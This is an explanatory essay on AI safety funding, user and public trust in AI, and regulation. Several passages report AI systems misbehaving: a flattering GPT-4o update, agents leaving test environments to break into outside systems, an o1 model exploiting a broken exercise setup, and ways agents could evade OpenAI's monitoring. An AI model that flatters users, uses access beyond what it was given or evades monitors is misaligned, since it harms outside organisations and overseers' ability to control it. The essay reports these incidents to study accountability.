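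Someone Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter, because money for safety is worth less if AI stalls. That is plausible for dangers from future systems, but a hospital would still be using a model that invents facts, and its developer would have less to spend on fixing the problem.

Money from successful capability research now pays for much of the outside work on failures. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on the valuations of the companies being evaluated. An evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares might hesitate to publish something that would lower the share price. The blog essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round,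 and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The essay acknowledges that SaferAI has downgraded companies three times, but objects that no rule requires it to disclose these ties.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. This removes the private motive, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still rises and falls with their value. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that outside evaluators can resist such pressure. Bias would be harder to see in what evaluators choose to investigate, because a decision not to investigate produces no review to examine.

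### The objection to a few large donors

Other critics think the money makes researchers too alarmed. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. According to Fortune (2025), Weiss-Blatt traces much of these groups' money to a small circle of effective altruist donors, who had put more than $1 billion into the subject, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. If a few people decide which dangers deserve study, they can make their own worries look like a scientific consensus.

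These totals vary widely. Weiss-Blatt's later tally came to $2.9 billion, but it mixes different categories of spending, so it doesn't measure research on failures. A Bull Moose Project report, quoted at second hand in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, puts spending by a network of donors around Coefficient at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. 80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion, so the $5.9 billion probably includes money for other purposes. Coefficient does give large sums to global health and animal welfare. The critics' case doesn't depend on the larger figures, since nobody disputes that one funder dominates.

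Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack both majority voter support and paying customers. On AI, he said that governments move too slowly and that one wouldn't necessarily want companies regulating themselves. Tuna responded to concerns about concentrated funding in an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), saying that over $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025 came from other donors. That was about a fifth of the total, which was over $1 billion, and one couple supplied most of the rest.

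Most safety papers at the leading conferences have no tie to a dedicated safety funder, so Coefficient could not set the agenda for the whole field. It has much more influence over independent evaluation and new organisations, which may have no other source of money. Research on a failure that interests neither customers nor Coefficient, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, has few sources of funding.

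### What governments pay for now

Public money would meet several of these objections, because it doesn't depend directly on AI shares and voters have some say in it. But the public programmes aimed at known failures are small. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend, in grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, roughly the size of Coefficient's single grant to Redwood. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that and Anthropic is also a partner, so some of the fund's money comes from companies whose models have the failures being studied.

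In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for a federal AI safety institute in 2024. Berger says such institutes have had trouble keeping their staff, and thinks donors can help train the people regulators will later hire.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the defence research agency DARPA to lead a programme on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack, but it specified no funding. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. ALPAC had applied much the same test, asking whether the research would meet an operational need. In 1966 the agencies could do without machine translation because they had thousands of translators,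 so a list of its failures was a reason to stop. A government that has already decided to use AI has more reason to pay for work on its failures.

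## How knowledge of failures changes the trust of users and software developers

Research on an AI system's failures benefits people who already use the system if it helps them decide which answers to check. An average score doesn't help with that decision, even if it is accurate.

### Why the location of errors matters more than the average

Suppose an archivist asks a model 100 questions, 20 of them about the birthdays of little-known people. The model gets 10 answers wrong, all of them about those birthdays. The table shows how many errors remain, assuming that a check always catches an error.

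| What the archivist knows | Answers checked | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The model is 90% accurate | None | 10 |
| The model is 90% accurate | 20, chosen at random | About 8 |
| The model is 90% accurate | All 100 | 0 |
| The model gets birthdays wrong | The 20 birthdays | 0 |

If each check takes three minutes, an archivist who knows only that the average accuracy is 90% needs five hours to check all 100 answers and catch every error, while one who knows that all the errors are in the 20 birthdays needs an hour. The 90% average is also misleading for any single answer, because half of the birthdays are wrong and everything else is right. Calibrated trust here means doubting the 20 birthdays and accepting the other 80 answers.

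A stronger model could be less useful to this archivist. If a new version made only 5 errors but scattered them unpredictably, checking 20 answers would leave about 4 errors, while checking 20 of the older model's answers would leave none because its fault is known. Halving the number of errors helps everyone who never checks, but someone who can check a few answers may benefit more from finding out where the errors are.

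Real failures are rarely this easy to anticipate. The archivist can recognise a question about an obscure person, but not one about a fact that appeared only once in the model's training text. In cases like the second, the model would have to indicate which answers are doubtful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes *calibration*, estimating the average error rate, from *discrimination*, identifying which answers are wrong, and argues that models are much better at calibration.

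In a simulation in the same paper, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong and separates its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as published methods allow. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it must also withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, the user would get about 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and lose 39 right answers.

People can make good use of a description of where an AI system fails, at least in simple tasks. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which a total of 225 participants worked with an AI system to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some participants also read short descriptions of how the system performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together, because people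 caught more of the system's failures and relied on it more where it was more accurate than they were. A warning about a weak spot can therefore increase reliance elsewhere. But somebody has to find the weak spots first, and they are easier to describe for a system that identifies birds than for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

### What people do after seeing errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports five studies in which participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or a human. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and make mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

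Seeing errors lowered stated trust and reliance in these studies, and it made decisions worse because people rejected the better forecaster. But participants had to choose one forecaster for all later predictions. They couldn't use the model only where it was strong, and they didn't know which forecasts would be wrong. A chatbot user can decide separately whether to rely on each answer.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach studied how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust in it. They told participants how accurate a model had been on test data, then let them observe its accuracy in practice. They measured reliance by how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's, and asked about trust separately. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust,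 and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on what people observed. A company's advertised accuracy may therefore matter less once customers have used the product for a while.

Users' own experience of a model is also incomplete. If the archivist's colleagues each tried 10 of the 100 questions at random, about a third of them would see no errors. A colleague who never asked about birthdays would think the model perfect, and one who asked only about birthdays would find it wrong half the time. Even if they all described their experience honestly, most would have the wrong idea of when to trust the model.

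### When a model expresses doubt

A standard warning that AI can make mistakes gives users a reason to check but no way to choose what to check. Warnings can also affect several things at once, so *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, measured three of them separately: general trust in language models, trust in them compared with ordinary web search for five kinds of health task, and people's confidence in deciding when to rely on them. Someone could trust chatbots less after a warning and still prefer them to a search engine for explaining a diagnosis. Feeling more confident about judging an answer also wouldn't prove that a person judges it better.

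A more specific approach is for the model to express doubt about individual answers, and the wording it uses has a very large effect on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for the more neutral "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The paper's percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

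If people reject nearly every answer that opens with doubt, including those that are right, then a model that hedged every answer would be about as useful as one that always declined to answer.

*I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI's expressions of doubt improve users' decisions. In a pre-registered experiment (one whose plan is published in advance), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, but got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

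In this experiment, then, disclosure lowered trust and improved decisions.

When they see only a language model's ordinary explanations, people are poor at spotting its wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

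The models therefore contained information about their errors that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. To simulate a model that conveys its confidence accurately, they kept only participants' responses to versions whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' ratings came closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, they didn't get more right.

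These participants had little basis for choosing a different answer from the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Doubting an answer improves a decision only if the person's alternative is more likely to be right. Doubting a birthday helps the archivist, who can check a reliable record. Someone who knows no physics and doubts an answer about colliding carts still has to guess among the other options.

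Whether disclosing failures improves decisions also depends on the type of question. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one, but with four options they must still choose among three. An experiment can therefore find that disclosure helps people judge better when to trust an AI without improving their decisions, because they also need a way to find the right answer.

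*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gave participants links and a search tool for checking medical answers. Many participants checked frequently even when the model expressed no uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. The seriousness of medical questions and the prominent placement of the tools may have encouraged this checking. Others trusted the AI and saw no need to check. When the interface displayed uncertainty, several participants complained that they didn't know where the figures came from, which made the figures hard to act on.

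Some people seem to have changed their behaviour before any experiment begins because they already know that AI models hallucinate. A new general warning is therefore less likely to have much effect, since the people most willing to listen have already heard a similar one. They could still learn something new from information about a particular answer if it came from a source they understand.

### Developers use AI more but trust it conditionally

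Software developers are a useful group to study because many use AI for hours a day and can often test its output. The programming site Stack Overflow surveys developers every year. The table combines its figures as reported in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), Tech.co's *Survey*, The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) and Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

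| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Have a favourable view of them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 percentage points while trust in accuracy fell by 10, so neither stated trust nor actual reliance is a good measure of the other.

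Stack Overflow's summary of the 2026 results reports a "huge increase" in trust, from 31% to more than 87%, mostly because the survey question changed. The 2026 survey offered several kinds of conditional trust, and 48% of the 14,304 respondents chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A developer who said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy could choose that option without changing their mind. Another 16% trusted AI only for low-risk work, and 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% didn't trust it for most work.

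The favourable share rose by only two points, too little to show a recovery. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Responses fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to about 31,000 in 2026. Developers who now take their questions to AI may visit the site less and never see the survey, which could make the remaining respondents more sceptical of AI than developers in general.

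The new question is still more informative than the old one because it asks when people trust AI. The most common answer resembles the archivist's approach of relying on a model where errors are easy to catch. Reported use fits this pattern. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Developers can spot mistakes more easily in code they know, and mistakes in a live system affect customers immediately. But developers may write more code in familiar areas anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that they are avoiding known failures.

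Daily users are more favourable than respondents overall, at 71% compared with 62%. Regular use may make people more favourable, or people who already like AI may use it more often. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right.

### What developers believe about their own speed

Developers' trust in AI is calibrated when it matches how well AI works for them. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, tested how AI affects developers' speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they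 could use any tool or none, but they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The result was the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus 1. A negative result means AI saved time.

| | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
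| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, which would shorten a two-hour task to 96 minutes. The measured effect was a slowdown that would lengthen the same task to about 143 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 16 developers, but the whole range of 2% to 39% is a slowdown.

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants overreacted to forecasting mistakes they could see clearly, whereas these developers didn't notice that AI was slowing them down. A wrong forecast is easy to see next to the correct figure, but a developer who does a task with AI can't see how long the same task would have taken without it. People who use a tool every day can therefore still hold a false belief about it when they have nothing to compare its failure with. The developers probably lost time because of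 their false belief, since they could have left the AI off whenever they expected it to slow them down.

Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown is partly due to the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. The result doesn't show that AI slowed down other developers, or that later models would slow down the same developers.

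The trial soon became difficult to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (with a range of uncertainty from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so both ranges include no effect.

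Becker and colleagues consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they can't say by how much.

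The refusals are evidence of how much developers rely on AI. A developer from the original trial, who had presumably heard about the slowdown, said of joining again: "I really like using AI!" Evidence of a failure may have little effect on people who enjoy the tool and expect the next version to be better, an expectation that was probably right in this case.

Developers may also be better at judging where AI helps than how much it helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers had some ability to pick out the tasks that suited AI, even though they overestimated the total gain.

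Knowing about the original result may have made METR's own staff more cautious in estimating how much AI helped them. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, which account for time spent on less useful tasks, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's best guess is that its staff knew about the gap between belief and measurement and corrected for it. They may also have corrected too much, or their work may have suited AI less.

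METR doesn't consider the median gains in value implausible, but it suspects that very high individual estimates are overstated. It looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

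Beliefs about these tools also go out of date quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in November in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Every participant had AI, so the study doesn't measure the gain over working without it. But it does suggest that developers who formed their opinion of AI in early 2025 were judging tools unlike the current ones.

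### Whether research on failures changes trust

These experiments and surveys link trust to what people are told and what they experience. They don't measure how researchers divide their attention, so they can't show that more work on failures would make trust better calibrated. They support one part of that argument, that people can make better decisions when they learn where a system fails and have some way to act on it. Someone has to discover a failure before users can be told about it, so research is necessary, but it may not be enough.

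Researchers have written a great deal about hallucination, so it is a good test of whether knowing about a failure changes users' trust. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study still did only slightly better than chance at identifying wrong answers. They may have known that models invent facts, but they saw nothing on the screen to indicate which ones were invented. The models' internal confidence would have helped, but participants weren't shown it.

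If research attention improves trust, users should recognise well-studied failures better than little-studied ones, especially in products that tell them about the findings. One could test this by measuring how well users judge each kind. A company could also run a more direct experiment by showing half of its users a description of where a new model goes wrong, then recording which answers each group checks and how many errors it catches.

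## Public trust, incidents and pressure on companies

People can distrust AI without having seen it make an error, and their distrust can affect companies through elections, laws and lawsuits. Surveys measure this distrust in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the question asked.

### What Americans say

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* covers a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, in which 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two percentage points of that since.

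*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted from 17 to 23 February. In it, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots rose from a third to about half, though Pew changed the wording of the question about chatbot use.

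Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the figures for 2023 and 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% recorded in 2023.

Gallup also asked whether AI does certain tasks better or worse than people. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said worse fell by seven points for driving a car and five points for giving medical advice. Americans now think somewhat better of AI's abilities but no better of its effect on society, so more capability alone doesn't seem to win people over.

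AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 members of the public in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. It found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

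Experts and the public disagree much less about companies. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, about the same as the public's 59%, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. An expert can expect great benefits from AI and still doubt the companies building it, so the public's distrust can't simply be due to ignorance of the technology.

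### Same models, different countries

One explanation for distrust is that companies emphasise new capabilities over known failures. Researchers can test this by comparing countries, because people in most of the world use much the same models.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It comes from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which helped to fund it. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. One question was how willing people were to trust AI, with each person asked at random about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring. Overall, 46% were willing, ranging from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland.

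Research emphasis does not explain the 54-point gap in trust between Nigeria and Finland. If it were the main cause of distrust, people using the same products should distrust them to a similar degree. Even if a lack of safety research had lowered trust in AI companies by ten points in every country, the gap would be the same.

The test isn't perfect. Many people in China use Chinese models, but leaving China out doesn't change the highest or lowest figure. Models also tend to make more mistakes in languages with little training text, so Nigerians and Finns don't have quite the same experience. That should lower trust among Nigerians who use local languages, yet trust is highest in Nigeria.

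Online surveys are a bigger problem because in a poorer country they can miss people without good internet access. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education trust AI more, so Nigeria's figure may be too high. But Norway and Finland are both rich and well connected, and more than half of Norwegians were willing to trust AI, about twice the Finnish share.

The comparison can't rule out an effect that lowers trust everywhere at once. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, and the share who found it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. They suggest that people became more aware of limitations such as hallucination as they used AI more. If so, known failures do affect public trust, and some of the fall may come from people judging AI more accurately. But safety's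 share of papers at the leading conferences rose over the same two years, so a shift in published research away from safety can't explain the fall.

### Jobs, institutions, news and use

Worry about jobs could well explain recent changes in the United States. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The table gives the change by age group, calculated from Pew's figures.

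| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 → 2026 | Change | More concerned than excited, 2024 → 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% → 73% | +12 | 39% → 55% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% → 74% | +8 | 47% → 51% | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58% → 63% | +5 | 59% → 59% | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69% → 72% | +3 | 56% → 47% | −9 |

General concern grew more in age groups whose worry about jobs grew more. Four groups are too few to prove a cause, and something else may have made young people gloomier about both. But all four groups had access to the same models, so research emphasis doesn't explain why concern rose among the young and fell among people aged 50 to 64.

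Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how strongly different beliefs predict trust in AI. Confidence in laws and in the organisations that develop and use AI had by far the largest weight, at 0.62, compared with only −0.08 for concern about AI's risks. The 0.62 probably overstates the effect, because believing that technology companies will use AI in the public interest is already close to trusting AI.

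Trust in AI regulation and AI companies moved in opposite directions among American Democrats and Republicans between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Although both groups were judging the same companies, distrust of AI companies rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans, which left the national figure unchanged.

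The effect of news coverage is harder to determine. According to Pew Research Center (2025), 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Many other countries showed the same pattern. Yet Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in those countries. People who are interested in AI may seek out news about it, so the South Korean figures don't show that coverage makes anyone more excited.

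In Gillespie and colleagues' data, personal use of AI correlates with trust in it at 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match). But Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT, and worry has grown fastest among the youngest adults. Using AI evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about its effect on their careers.

None of these surveys asked people how they think companies divide their research. An experiment could test whether this division affects trust by telling one random group that a company uses 6% of its research compute for safety, telling another that it uses 30%, and comparing how much the two groups trust the company.

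### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, that made it agree with users and praise them far too readily. Users posted examples online, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Researchers already knew about this kind of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so training on people's ratings can encourage sycophancy.

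OpenAI's account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was unusually frank. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and afterwards thought this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The new version did well in standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

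More research would therefore not have been enough, because the existing research had no influence on the decision to release. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised a test for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers. Its report on GPT-5 that August included a sycophancy test, on which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). The test was OpenAI's own, but the company now had a score it could try to improve.

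Users don't always push in that direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 the same month, many complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the developer site Hugging Face. Anthropic later described four cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

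This kind of failure was already known. In September 2024, OpenAI's report on its o1 model described a security exercise that was too broken to solve as intended. The model found a mistake in the setup around the exercise and used it to get the answer. No outside organisation was harmed, but the case showed that a model under test might use access nobody had meant to give it. By 2026, models were much better at finding such access.

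Both companies disclosed what had happened, though Anthropic at first overlooked one of its four cases. Anyone who used ChatGPT could see its flattery, but outsiders could learn about these break-ins only from the companies or from victims who noticed them.

The clearest change was in monitoring. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which examined OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July. Two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a major stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such training run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests that the breach and METR's findings both contributed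 to this change, but doesn't show how much.

Release decisions may also have changed. The model that OpenAI shelved in September reportedly had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, a failure similar to the one in July. OpenAI had just explained a break-in to the public, which gave it an extra reason not to release the model.

### Whether the incidents lowered trust

Polls show no clear drop in public trust after such incidents. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, after the flattering update. In February 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told an AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

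Opinion of AI even improved that autumn, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). In its survey of 1 to 5 October, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. People had been hearing good news about AI as well as bad.

Other polls suggest that the incidents may have directed distrust at companies. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four Americans said technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half thought slowing AI development would be good (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). Approval of AI and political pressure on companies can rise together, because a person can like a chatbot and also want stricter rules for its maker.

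### Duties to test and disclose

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models could cause large-scale harm. The latter must test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

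The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1.4 billion, slightly more than the company appears to spend each year on compute for safety research. If the company thinks a fine that large is likely, avoiding it could justify a lot of extra testing.

On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent break-ins, which might start that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies in October how they contain and test their models.

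The companies may have a strong defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in question. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and investigators could argue that a test fell into that category once an agent reached somebody else's servers. If the companies' defence succeeds, the Act would not cover the stage at which these failures occurred.

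American states have passed narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody could therefore go unreported, unless it involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

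States can also use older laws against failures that these acts don't cover. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. They relied on consumer protection law, following New Mexico's case against Meta. Such a lawsuit can make a company pay attention to effects on users that few researchers have studied.

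### Money for candidates who favour regulation

AI has also become a subject of campaign spending. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October on candidates of both parties in the 2026 US elections. Some of the donors are researchers at OpenAI or Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

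On the other side, a *super PAC* called Leading the Future opposes strict regulation. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. Technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future in 2025 with more than $100 million. By October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations for three months. Brockman had cancelled a further $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected.

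Hashim and Irwin blame the break-ins and the public reaction to them, which they say made the group's positions untenable. Their own reporting apparently helped provoke the staff revolt, so they aren't neutral observers. The group did get one result it wanted when Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a primary for Congress after the group had spent $8.2 million opposing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

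Public distrust makes spending on candidates who promise AI regulation more likely to work, because that promise is popular with voters, but distrust isn't the source of most of this money. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to both parties, told Curi that he acted because he feared industry spending would frighten politicians into silence. Company interests are also present on the safety side. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long campaigned for AI safety laws.

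None of the $48 million pays for research. Donors could have funded a lot of work on failures with that money, which is more than Britain's Alignment Project had to spend as of February. They are betting that a law would make companies spend far more on that work.

### Research or paperwork

A company could respond to such a law by looking for new failures and their causes, running existing tests, or writing reports about what it already does. The EU requires companies to reduce risks as well as test for them, which may lead them to fund some research. The state laws mainly require disclosure. None of these laws sets a minimum amount of research.

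Reports can be useful even if they contain no new research. METR was able to criticise Anthropic's monitoring because it had a risk report from the company to check. But if nobody with access examines a report, writing it may do nothing except take safety staff away from their experiments.

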